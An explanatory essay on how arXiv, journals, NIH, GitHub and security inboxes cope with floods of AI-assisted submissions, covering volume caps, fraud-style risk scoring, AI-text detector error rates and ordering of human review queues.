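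The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. According to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026), arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators. If they had divided September's papers evenly, each would have had about 135 to check.

arXiv's moderators had always been able to slow down individual submitters who sent far more papers than a person could plausibly write. Boboris explains that AI has made that number unclear. On October 1, 2026, arXiv replaced moderators' discretion with a fixed cap of two new submissions per submitter per calendar month, in every category. It kept a limit of three active submissions at a time, which 闻乐 (2026) dates to 2024. A rejected paper still counts toward the monthly cap because a moderator has spent time on it. Each paper counts only toward the cap of the person who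 submits it, not those of the co-authors.

arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Other servers have gone further. Cutts notes that the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF Preprints server, paused submissions to it indefinitely in August 2025. That amounts to a volume limit of zero.

### What October's record can show

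arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was a record, 4.4% above September. The cap didn't bring the total down in its first month, but that doesn't show it had no effect.

The comparison with September is weak, though. October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose only about 1%. At the growth rate of the previous two years, submissions would rise by almost 3% in a typical month without a cap. If autumn conference deadlines usually make October busier than September, the total might have been much higher without the cap. At least September's count is unlikely to include a rush to submit before the cap, because arXiv announced it on the day it took effect.

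A larger difficulty is that the cap limits papers per submitter and puts no ceiling on the number of submitters. Suppose that September's papers had come from 30,000 people, in these invented proportions:

| Submitters | Papers each | Total in September | Total if all obey the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | | 40,000 | 35,000 |

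The cap would remove 5,000 papers, an eighth of the total. October could still reach 42,000 in at least two ways. Everyone might obey the cap while the number of submitters grows by 20%, or prolific authors might have co-authors submit their extra 5,000 papers while underlying demand grows by 5%. A 20% rise in a month would be remarkable, so with these proportions evasion would be the more likely explanation. But if papers above the cap had made up only 2% of September's total, ordinary growth could have offset the reduction even if everyone had obeyed.

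Passing papers to co-authors to submit is easy. The day after the announcement, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would do it. Avasthi (2026) points out that arXiv's own FAQ advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that this would work equally well for a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale.

The number of submitters would rise under either explanation, so arXiv would have to check author lists to distinguish between the two. If the cap changed behavior, fewer people should appear as authors on three or more new papers a month, whoever submitted them. It would also help to know what share of September's papers were a submitter's third or later, since the cap could have removed at most that share. A fraud team would calculate this before introducing the limit, by running the rule on past cases.

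The total doesn't measure quality either. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* chart counts new submissions received, and 42,152 papers might take less work to screen than 40,363 if fewer of them were bad.

### The dispute over sizing science to moderators' hours

Avasthi, a biologist who campaigns for open science, objects to the cap's rationale. In her view, arXiv has tied the amount of science that can enter the record to the hours its volunteers can spare. Someone whose AI tools run analyses overnight may get from one result to the next in days, and the cap slows down the people moving fastest. She also thinks it restricts the wrong people, such as a lab that finishes three papers after two years' work or a student who wants to post her thesis chapters. Because rejections count toward the cap, authors may hold back unusual work they fear a moderator will decline.

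arXiv's main defense is fairness to everyone else in the queue. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Authors of good papers can then wait days or weeks for theirs to appear.

This answer is stronger than it may seem, because moderators' hours already limited arXiv before the cap. If 300 moderators can check only so many papers, the rest wait, and without a cap someone who sends one paper a month waits behind someone who sends ten. The cap moves much of that delay onto the frequent submitter's extra papers, without reducing the number of papers moderators can check.

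Avasthi would reply that arXiv should increase that amount by having software check papers, and she proposes fast treatment for papers that come with their data and code. arXiv says it needs time to improve its tools, so the two sides disagree less about the goal than about who should bear the burden until then. She has a good argument on that point, because if a small share of authors causes the trouble, a limit on rejected papers would target them more precisely than a limit on all papers. The student with three sound chapters could then post them all in one month.

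### Caps at a journal, a funder and GitHub

The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, or JPART (2026), has tried something like that. It received 45 to 50 manuscripts a month when its current editors took over in autumn 2023, and 119 in April 2026. Its cap on submissions took effect in July 2026. Under the full version, which applies from 2027, an author may submit three manuscripts a year, but if the first two are rejected before reaching referees, the author can't submit a third that year.

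JPART also counts a manuscript against every listed author. This makes it pointless for coauthors to take turns submitting, but it can hurt junior researchers. If a supervisor has already put her name on three manuscripts this year, her student can't submit a fourth with her, even if it is the student's first.

The medical research funder NIH accepts at most six applications a year from one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The limit covers new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions due on or after September 25, 2025. According to *NOT-OD-25-132*, the University of Maryland, Baltimore's explanation for its staff, NIH exempts training and conference grants and counts each application in the year the advisory council is due to consider it, which may be later than the year of submission.

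NIH adopted the cap because some investigators were sending far more applications than it traditionally expects, possibly with AI, which it considered unfair to others and a strain on review (*Apply Responsibly*, 2025). The formal notice mentions one investigator who sent more than 40 in a single round, according to Almeida's *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (2026). The same policy refuses applications "substantially developed by AI", which NIH has to find some way to detect, whereas it can enforce the cap just by counting applications.

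The cap can't do much to reduce NIH's overall workload. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. Even if each of them had submitted eight, a cap of six would have cut the total by less than 3%. The cap is more useful as protection against another applicant who submits 40, and it will matter more if AI makes such applicants common.

GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, lets maintainers set their own limits on submissions. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) allowed them to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with permission to change the code directly. In June it added a similar restriction for issues, the posts in which users report bugs or ask for features. Excluding strangers certainly leaves maintainers less to read, but the project also loses its usual way of finding new contributors.

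In June, GitHub also added a milder option that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Drafts don't count toward the cap (GitHub, 2026). GitHub later let organizations set the cap once for all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

This cap limits how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, whereas arXiv's monthly cap limits how many submissions someone can send. If a project allows two open pull requests and takes ten days to deal with each, an outsider can get through about six a month, but only two if each takes thirty days. The cap therefore tightens when maintainers fall behind, which protects them but also means that good contributors can submit less when a project is slow. A careless outsider can still keep sending new pull requests by closing her old ones.

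| | Limit | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month, 3 active at once | The submitter |
| JPART, from 2027 | 3 a year, or 2 if both are desk-rejected | Every listed author |
| NIH | 6 a year | Each principal investigator |
| GitHub projects | Maintainers choose how many may be open at once | Each account without write access |

GitHub's bypass list works like a fraud team's allow list, letting trusted contributors exceed the limit. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told fellow developers of the mapping program GRASS that he had left the list empty so that the limit would still protect the project if somebody hijacked a close collaborator's account. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a plan to exempt people automatically, based on signs such as an earlier merged pull request or account age. This would save maintainers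 work, but account age is a poor sign of trust because anyone can open accounts now and use them next year.

### When the submission is a security flaw

Caps are hardest to defend for security reports. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, accepts them as a temporary measure but calls them the wrong long-term answer. He argues that a vulnerability is a real risk and needs to be reported however busy the recipients are. Ellis helped build Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs that reward researchers for reporting flaws.

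Figures that Ellis took from a talk about Microsoft's inbox support his view. Microsoft now gets around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. About 24% contain nothing to fix, down from a peak of 42%, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that for each one. Engineers therefore spend at least 2,400 hours a month on worthless reports, which is full-time work for about fifteen people. But if the other 76% describe problems that need fixing, a cap that turned away 1,000 reports at random would save about 240 hours of work and lose 760 reports that Microsoft needed.

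A cap would affect people who send many reports, who may be careless users of AI or the best researchers in the field. Cantina, a platform for security findings, tries to separate the two groups by raising an account's limit as its reputation grows, as Rao explains in *Why can't I submit more findings*. People who reach the limit have to wait, and support staff can't make exceptions. That is reasonable for minor bugs, but Ellis's objection applies when a newcomer finds several serious flaws in her first week, since an attacker may find them while she waits.

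A security inbox that needs a cap on submissions should probably exempt reports of flaws that would do severe damage, but require a working demonstration to keep everyone from claiming the exemption. Preprint servers have less need for an exemption, because delaying a paper until the next month usually does little harm.

### What a volume limit is good for and how to tell that it has failed

A volume limit works well against a flood from relatively few sources. If 1,000 people each send 20 papers, a cap of two per person reduces 20,000 papers to 2,000, but the same cap removes nothing if 20,000 people each send one. Someone choosing a cap should look at how past submissions were spread among submitters before looking at the total.

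arXiv's cap is meant to stop a few authors from delaying everyone else, so arXiv should judge it by how long people who submit one paper a month wait for their papers to appear. If that wait hasn't shortened after several months, and growth in the number of submitters doesn't explain it, the cap has failed at its main purpose. A record monthly total doesn't matter much if the wait has shortened.

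Checking whom the cap stops is also worthwhile. If moderators had accepted 95% of the earlier papers from people who now reach the limit, compared with 90% for everyone else, the cap would be holding back some of the most reliable authors. This comparison is also the fairest way to settle part of the argument between Avasthi and arXiv, and arXiv already has the records needed.

Finally, a cap, like any other rule, can stay in place after it is no longer needed. JPART has called its cap a one-year pilot, listed what it will monitor, including reviewers' workload and authors' behavior, and scheduled a review for June 2027. arXiv has promised to monitor its cap and adjust it, but Avasthi notes that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the cap.

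## Scoring the risk of each submission

A volume limit stops a submitter's third paper of the month regardless of its quality. A *risk score* ranks cases by their estimated probability of being bad, so a team can treat two papers from the same person differently. Card companies routinely score payments, but few editors or maintainers have anything comparable. The score they can most easily buy comes from an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote the text rather than whether the submission is bad.

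### How a payment gets its score

Radar, Stripe's fraud-screening product, weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and reaches a decision in under 100 milliseconds. Stripe published those figures around 2023, along with the fraud rate of one payment in 1,000 and the 0.1% rate of wrongful blocks given earlier. A more recent product page, *Stop fraud without stopping growth*, reports $1.9 trillion in payments for 2025 but no newer rate of wrongful blocks for the whole network. It reports only that wrongly blocked payments fell by 83% at one customer, the AI company Anthropic. Other merchants can't infer much from that figure because Stripe chose the example.

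The characteristics, called features, are facts that software can look up or compute. Radar's include whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how many cards people have used from the same internet address. Stripe's engineers look for new features by reconstructing past attacks, and might notice a common pattern in throwaway email addresses. A feature for whether a business was under a distributed attack helped less than they had hoped, because the model was already detecting the same pattern from other features.

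An invented example shows how features combine. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999 before the shop looks at any details. Suppose a throwaway email address is 20 times as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones. Seeing one multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 999, or about a 2% chance of fraud. Suppose the buyer's internet address has also used ten cards this week, which is 50 times as common among fraudulent payments. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 1,000 to 999, or about a 50% chance. A shop that refuses orders above a 17% risk would accept a payment with either sign alone and refuse one with both.

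The multiplication assumes that the signs are independent within each group. If the genuine customers with throwaway addresses are mostly students who share a campus network, the two signs often occur together in honest payments, and the true chance of fraud is below 50%. Stripe started with fairly simple models, such as logistic regression, which combines features in roughly this way. It later moved to deep neural networks, which can learn that a sign's meaning depends on context. These networks need a lot of data, and Stripe's model was still improving after a tenfold increase in the number of payments used to train it. A journal with 1,000 manuscripts a month would probably do better with a simple model and a dozen features, which its editors could also understand.

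Merchants see the result as a number from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk. Radar allows payments that score from 65 to 74 by default, though some merchants can send them to a review queue. It blocks payments that score 75 or more unless the merchant changes the setting.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among the cases it puts at 20%, about 20% turn out to be bad. A model can rank every order correctly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives a 10% risk to orders that are fraudulent 20% of the time, a shop with a 17% threshold will approve orders that it should refuse. A shop can fix this by sorting past cases into bands by score, counting how many in each band were bad, and correcting the scores to match. Until a merchant has done this, she shouldn't read a Stripe score of 75 as a 75% chance of fraud.

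Calibration also fails when the base rate changes. Suppose a journal built its model when 30% of manuscripts were bad, and the share has since risen to 60%. The odds that a random manuscript is bad have risen from 3:7 to 6:4, a factor of 3.5. If the old model gives a manuscript a 20% chance of being bad, or odds of 1:4, multiplying by 3.5 corrects the odds to 3.5:4, a 47% chance. This correction works only if good and bad manuscripts each still look the way they used to.

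AI-text detectors need the same care. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calculated the cutoff at which each detector best separated human from machine writing. For Pangram, a commercial detector, the best cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 0.999 for résumés. Some of that difference is harmless, because a detector that separates two groups almost perfectly will work about equally well at many cutoffs. Still, an editor who borrows a cutoff from another kind of text should test it on old manuscripts first.

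### One card at many shops

Two fraud systems can give the same payment different scores. One reason, according to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, is that one provider may see activity at several companies and another at only one. Suppose a thief uses one laptop to try a different stolen card at each of 40 shops in an afternoon. Each shop sees an ordinary first-time customer, but a company that processes payments for all 40 sees that the same device has used 40 cards.

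Stripe puts the chance that it has already seen the card behind a charge at 92%, so it has already seen many of the customers who are new to a particular shop. When it catches a stolen card at one business, it also flags the device and internet address for other businesses and payment methods. Companies can share a score without sharing everything behind it. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, reports that the bank Capital One receives Radar's scores while deciding whether to authorize a payment. A Capital One executive said this makes the bank more likely to approve legitimate payments.

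Like a single shop, a journal usually sees only what is sent to it. If a paper mill sends one manuscript to twelve journals, or one person sends thirty manuscripts to thirty journals, each editor sees only one. Journals could share a fingerprint of each text, a short code that reveals near-duplicates without revealing the content. They could also share how many manuscripts an account has under review elsewhere and any proven problems, such as an invented reference.

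Confidentiality rules out much of the rest, because authors submit unpublished work in confidence and proposals contain ideas that a rival could use. When the AI conference NeurIPS (2026) had Pangram score its position papers, its agreement required Pangram to retain no data. That protects authors, but a company that keeps no data can't recognize the same paper when it is submitted elsewhere, so it lacks the advantage that Stripe gets from its network.

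Teams that run security inboxes have an even stronger reason for secrecy, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Within the limits of data protection law, they could still share that an account had sent twenty baseless reports. Public projects need no arrangement for sharing pull request histories, because any maintainer can look up what a submitter has done elsewhere. Journals and funders would probably be safest sharing narrow findings that anyone can check, rather than desk rejections, which are opinions and often mean only that the paper didn't suit the journal.

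### What a flag means at different base rates

Let b be the base rate, r the recall of a test, and f the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this formula to the invented journal with 1,000 manuscripts a month, 300 of them bad, and to 100,000 card payments. The first two rows use the same test, which flags 60% of bad cases and 2% of good ones. The third row uses a detector that is always right about whether an author used AI, on the assumption that authors used AI for 95% of bad manuscripts and 60% of good ones.

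| | Bad cases flagged | Good cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, ordinary test | 180 of 300 | 14 of 700 | 93% |
| Card payments, ordinary test | 60 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 3% |
| Journal, perfect detector of AI use | 285 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 40% |

An editor can therefore get good results from a test that would be useless for card payments, where a fraud team needs a much lower error rate on genuine cases. With the 0.1% error rate on genuine payments that Stripe reports, a test that caught 60% of fraud would have a precision of about 38%. Given the costs assumed earlier, the journal's 194 flagged manuscripts are still worth a first look, which would take only 32 of the 100 available hours.

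The perfect detector's precision of 40% is barely above the 30% that the journal would get by choosing manuscripts at random. A better detector wouldn't help, because this one already makes no mistakes about AI use. Its precision is low because AI use is only about 1.6 times as common among bad manuscripts as among good ones, while the ordinary test's flag is 30 times as common among bad manuscripts. At Organization Science, AI scores above 70% were about 2.5 times as common among the manuscripts that editors desk-rejected as among the rest. A score that high is some evidence against a manuscript, but not enough to justify rejecting it.

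The same detector is more useful for clearing manuscripts than for flagging bad ones. Only 15 of the 295 manuscripts it doesn't flag are bad (5%), so an editor could reasonably send most of the 295 straight to referees. This would work only while some authors still write without AI and the others don't learn to disguise their use of it.

### How often detectors flag human writing

Real detectors also make mistakes. The cleanest way to count their false positives is to run them on text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, as four recent tests did. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages from novels, résumés, news, blogs and two kinds of customer review. Epoch AI, a research group, ran detector versions from June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers and scientists. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues,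 2026) started with 3,499 peer reviews written for AI conferences by 2017. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts from 2013–15. The last two teams also had language models polish the human text and ran the detectors on the polished versions.

| | Human text flagged as AI (Pangram / GPTZero) | AI-polished human text flagged as AI (Pangram / GPTZero) |
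|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | At most 0.8% / 2.4% in any genre | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 0% / 0% | Not tested |
| Saha and colleagues | 0% / 1% | 3.1% / 3.4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% / 0% | 64% / 38% |

The best commercial detectors rarely flag purely human text. A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean as many as 240 false accusations a month at a server that receives 40,000 papers. Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's cutoffs using the same texts they tested it on, which makes all the detectors look more accurate than they are. Other products do much worse. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, flagged 4% of Epoch AI's human passages, most of them fiction. An older open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human text in Jabarian and Imas's test, depending on the genre.

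The results for polished text probably differ so much because the instructions differed. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning and structure, and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose, which is likely to produce heavier rewriting. When Saha and colleagues loosened their instructions, Pangram labeled around 20% of the polished reviews as AI. A busy author who pastes in a paragraph and asks for improvements may well get the heavier rewriting. The detector can identify that a model chose many of the words, but not who did the research.

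A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts an institution counts as AI use. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were included. An editor who treats every non-human label as suspicious will therefore wrongly flag far more human writing than the table suggests.

Detectors may be especially likely to misjudge writers whose first language isn't English. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors mislabeled a large share of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-generated. One flagged nearly 98% of them, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification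 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on a much larger sample of 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each before and after correction by a professional editor. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the writers and their ideas were the same. The study tested no leading commercial detector and had no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company.

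It is therefore unclear whether the best detectors are still biased against non-native writers' own prose. But those writers have more reason to ask a chatbot to translate or polish their work, so a detector could flag them more often even if it never flagged purely human text.

### Pangram's analysis of ICLR

The best-known use of an AI-text detector on scientific work comes from Pangram, the company that sells the detector. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes its submissions and reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran Pangram's software on about 19,000 papers and more than 70,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. The software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in over half. It estimated that 9% of the papers had more than 50% AI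 text.

Emi ran the same model on reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated, so few of the 15,899 are likely to be purely human. The 21% is probably still too high, because the software often can't distinguish a fully generated review from one that a person and a model wrote together. Saha and colleagues had language models expand the key points from human reviews, and Pangram labeled over 90% of the results as AI. An ICLR reviewer who read the paper, noted her objections and had a chatbot write them up could easily be in the 21%.

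Emi also found that papers with more AI text received lower review scores. This is consistent with the desk rejections at Organization Science, but the scores are a doubtful measure of quality because reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores.

### When AI writing breaks the rules

NeurIPS had a better reason to use a detector. Its position paper track required authors to write the papers substantially themselves, so the organizers were screening for AI authorship itself rather than using it as a proxy for quality. Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share it flags. With passages of about 300 words, it flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 papers. The organizers worried that a few machine-written sentences could get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 43%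 to 13%.

They rejected 178 papers, using cutoffs that depended on the other evidence. A score of 90% was enough by itself. The cutoff fell to 80% if an author had sent several solo papers or had another paper rejected, and to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors got a chance to supply proof of human work.

Lowering the cutoff as other evidence accumulates follows the same logic as multiplying odds. But if an author's other rejection also came from Pangram, the two results aren't independent, because a writing style that causes one false positive may cause another. The organizers had tested Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and it flagged none of them, even at the 50% level. Their test of permitted uses, such as proofreading, included only ten short samples.

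### Features closer to the target

Moderators used to judge a paper quickly by how well it engaged with earlier research and methods. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, says this no longer works because skimming often can't reveal AI slop (*Flooded Zones Part 1*, DSHR's Blog, 2026). Features are now more useful if software can verify them and they bear directly on whether the work is sound.

One way to score a submission's risk is to check whether its references exist. Topaz and colleagues (2026) audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in The Lancet, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Their software checked 97.1 million references with identifiers from the medical index PubMed against the official records. A language model set aside harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. The software then searched four databases for the remaining mismatched references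 and counted one as fabricated only if none of the databases had it.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Such papers made up about one in 2,828 of those from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 by early 2026. The possible sources given in the letter are paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI, but according to Practical Neurology, the cause couldn't be determined from the audit. Review articles had the highest rate, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. This gives some support to arXiv's decision to be stricter with review articles, although arXiv's rule concerns computer science.

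In a check of 500 cases, the system's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were probably not fabricated. Even that precision requires a tiny error rate per reference. If the software had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the total number of references it reported. An author should still get the chance to produce the source before anyone accuses her.

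The check catches little by itself. At the audit's rate of one paper in 277, it would flag about four of the hypothetical journal's 1,000 monthly manuscripts. The true figure is probably higher, since the audit covered papers that had already passed peer review, omitted the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and did not measure recall. But most of the 300 bad manuscripts would still have real references.

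arXiv's one-year ban relies on similar evidence. The Next Web lists invented references, a chatbot's remarks to the author, and tables that still contain an instruction to fill in the real numbers. An author can dispute this kind of evidence because anyone can look at it. She can't do much with a detector's score of 0.9, which doesn't point to anything that she could check.

Software submissions offer stronger tests. A project can automatically build the code in a pull request and run the project's existing tests on it, in an isolated environment in case the code is malicious. A failure is good evidence that the submission isn't ready, but code that passes may still be a change nobody wants. The best feature for scoring a security report is a demonstration that triggers the flaw on an unmodified copy of the program. Someone still has to check that the demonstration does what the report claims,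 since a program can crash without giving an attacker anything useful.

### Submitters without a record

A submitter's record is often one of the most informative features, but newcomers have no record. If software stores "no accepted papers" for both a first-time author and someone with ten rejections, the first-time author will get a worse score because of the other's rejections. A better model marks the newcomer's record as missing and starts from the base rate among newcomers.

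This can still be hard on newcomers. Suppose half of the invented journal's manuscripts come from newcomers, and 50% of those are bad, compared with 10% of those from known authors. A manuscript shows a warning sign that is twice as common among bad manuscripts as among good ones. If the author is known, the odds that the manuscript is bad rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or an 18% chance. If the author is a newcomer, they rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67% chance, which is the journal's threshold for rejecting a manuscript unread. Both scores are calibrated, but the newcomer's manuscript could be rejected unread because of how other newcomers have behaved.

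One safeguard is to use submitters' records only to speed up known submitters, and to reject a manuscript unread only for something in the manuscript itself. The journal would have to take a first look at more newcomers' manuscripts, but it would also find the good ones. arXiv's endorsement rule instead lets a new author rely on an established author's reputation. An endorsement is easy to get for a student in a large department and much harder for someone who works alone.

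Shared records would help some newcomers, because an author who is new to one journal may have published ten sound papers elsewhere. But they would also spread mistakes. If one journal records a real reference as invented because its database was incomplete, every journal that sees the record may distrust the author. She therefore needs a way to see the entry and have it corrected.

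## Running the human review queue

The invented journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a month, and its staff have time to give 600 of them a first look. Fraud teams have the same shortage on a larger scale, so they judge a model by how well it selects the few cases that investigators can check.

### Precision within the day's capacity

Suppose a bank's investigators can phone 100 cardholders a day. The bank ranks the day's payments by score and gives them the top 100. It makes no difference whether the model ranks a payment 5,000th or 50,000th, because nobody will look at it. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* therefore measures precision among the top k alerts, where k is the number investigators can check in a day.

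In the Handbook's example, which uses simulated payments, 26 of one day's top 100 alerts were fraudulent, a precision of 0.26. Even a perfect model would have scored 0.55, because there were only 55 frauds left to find that day. Six days later precision was down to 0.19, mainly because there were only 41 frauds to find. The model caught 19 of them, or 46%, compared with 47% on the first day.

A more common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random fraud above a random genuine payment. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* calls it poorly suited to fraud, and an invented example shows why. Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. Model A puts 60 frauds in its top 100 and scatters the other 40 at random among the remaining payments. Model B spreads all 100 frauds evenly over its top 500. B has the higher AUC, 0.98 against 0.80, but investigators with time for 100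 calls would find 60 frauds with A and 20 with B.

Investigators check all of a card's recent payments in one call, so the Handbook counts cards as well as payments. Similarly, a security team can treat five reports of the same flaw as one case, and an editor can look at one account's four manuscripts together.

### Ordering the queue by expected loss

*The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (2021) describes investigators as choosing the cases "most likely to be fraudulent, or most worthy of investigation", two criteria that can pick out very different cases.

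The bank's investigators review payments that the bank has already approved. A stolen card stays open if nobody reviews it, so a review saves an expected pL, where p is the probability of fraud and L is the loss the review would prevent. When the losses are similar, ranking by fraud score works well because it puts the riskiest cards first.

A shop that reviews orders before shipping can also refuse them without a look. It would otherwise choose whichever mistake is cheaper on average, so a look that always gives the right answer saves, before its own cost,

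min(pL, (1 − p)M)

The table uses the earlier costs, with goods that cost the shop 80% of the price and a $15 dispute fee.

| Order | Chance of fraud | Decision without a look | Saved by a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | Refuse | $2 |
| $100 | 17% | Approve | $16 |
| $1,000 | 5% | Approve | $41 |

The reviewer should start at the bottom of this table, with the order that has the lowest score. The $100 order has a 90% risk of fraud, so the shop can refuse it and expect to lose only $2 of profit. A 5% risk on a $1,000 order is worth much more of her time.

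Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) proved in *A new perspective on classification* that a team should review cases in order of expected payoff, highest first, even if it doesn't know how many it will get through. Suppose the team will certainly reach the first case in the queue but has only a 50% chance of reaching the second. If one case is worth $40 and the other $10, putting the $40 case first yields $45 on average, compared with $30 if it goes second. The same reasoning applies to any two places in the queue, because the team is always at least as likely to reach the earlier one.

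They also trained four kinds of model on 14 data sets, three about fraud and the rest about lending, marketing and customers who leave. The model that ranked cases for precision averaged 66% precision, compared with 61% for the one that ranked them for profit, but the second model earned about 45% more. The results varied widely between data sets, and the costs were assumed, such as a flat 10 for each fraud investigation.

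The proof assumes that every case takes the same time to check. Security reports take from two to eight hours, so a maintainer should rank them by expected saving divided by checking time. A report that takes two hours to check and saves 10 hours on average should come before one that takes eight hours and saves 20.

### How much merchants review by hand

In the latest Merchant Risk Council survey, from late 2025, merchants reviewed an average of 21% of their orders by hand, down from 23% a year earlier and 25% in 2024. They declined 18% of the orders they reviewed. Part of the latest fall may be because the sample now includes more European merchants, who review a slightly smaller share of their orders than North American ones.

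The Council's own members, many of them large companies, reviewed only 8% of orders by hand and declined 22% of those. But just 52 members answered the question, and the previous year's figure was 3%, so these results don't establish a trend.

Reviews can be worthwhile even when reviewers accept 82% of orders. Reviewing a $100 order is most useful when its chance of fraud is close to the 17% threshold, and only about one in six such orders would be fraudulent. A manager should worry more if reviewers accept 99% of orders, or refuse 99%, because software could then make nearly all the same decisions.

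Many merchants don't plan to solve the problem by hiring. In the same survey, 52% of senior fraud staff expected spending on people to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

### The journal's 600 looks

The journal's test flagged 194 manuscripts, 180 of them bad. Without a first look, the journal would return a flagged manuscript, since its 93% chance of being bad is above the 67% threshold. But 7.2% of flagged manuscripts are good, and returning a good one loses 12 hours, so a first look would save an average of 0.87 hours per flagged manuscript.

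Of the 806 manuscripts that the test didn't flag, 120 (14.9%) are bad. Sending an unflagged manuscript to referees without a first look therefore loses an average of 14.9% of 6 hours, or 0.89 hours. A first look at an unflagged manuscript saves slightly more time than a first look at a flagged one, so the journal should return all 194 flagged manuscripts unread, give 600 of the others a first look, and send the remaining 206 straight to referees.

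The alternative is to look at the flagged manuscripts first and use the other 406 looks on unflagged ones:

| | Unflagged first | Flagged first |
|---|---|---|
| Returned unread | 194 | 0 |
| Sent straight to referees | 206 | 400 |
| Good manuscripts lost | 14 | 0 |
| Bad manuscripts sent to referees | 31 | 60 |
| Hours lost, besides the looks | 352 | 357 |

The two plans differ by only 5 hours a month. If the editors valued a good paper at 12.4 hours instead of 12, looking at a flagged manuscript would be worth as much as looking at an unflagged one, and at 13 hours the journal should clearly look at the flagged ones first. No editor can estimate this value, M, that precisely. The journal would lose 888 hours if it did no first looks at all, so doing them matters far more than choosing between these plans.

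When the totals are this close, I expect an editor to prefer the flagged-first plan because it rejects no submission unread. Even an editor who cares only about hours has a reason to prefer it, since the calculation assumes perfect readers and this plan holds up better when they make mistakes.

### Microsoft's queue and the rule of never missing a bug

Many security teams never reject a plausible report unread. Ellis says the queues he helped build at Bugcrowd followed the principle that nobody should ever dismiss a real vulnerability. Reviewing an empty report takes an hour. If the team dismisses a real one, the flaw stays open and the researcher learns that reporting to this team isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. In effect, the principle sets M so high that only near-certainty justifies a rejection.

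This worked while plausible but false reports were rare. Obvious junk is quick to close, but a report that looks real may take a skilled person an hour to disprove. AI can produce such reports in huge numbers, and the never-miss rule requires reviewers to spend that time on every one.

A manager who tracks only the percentage of reports with nothing to fix may think things are improving even as reviewers spend more time on them. In the Microsoft figures that Ellis reports, that share has fallen from 42% to 24%, but at 10,000 reports a month, the empty ones take at least 2,400 hours. When Microsoft received 1,000 reports a month, empty reports would have taken only 420 hours even if they had made up 42% of the total.

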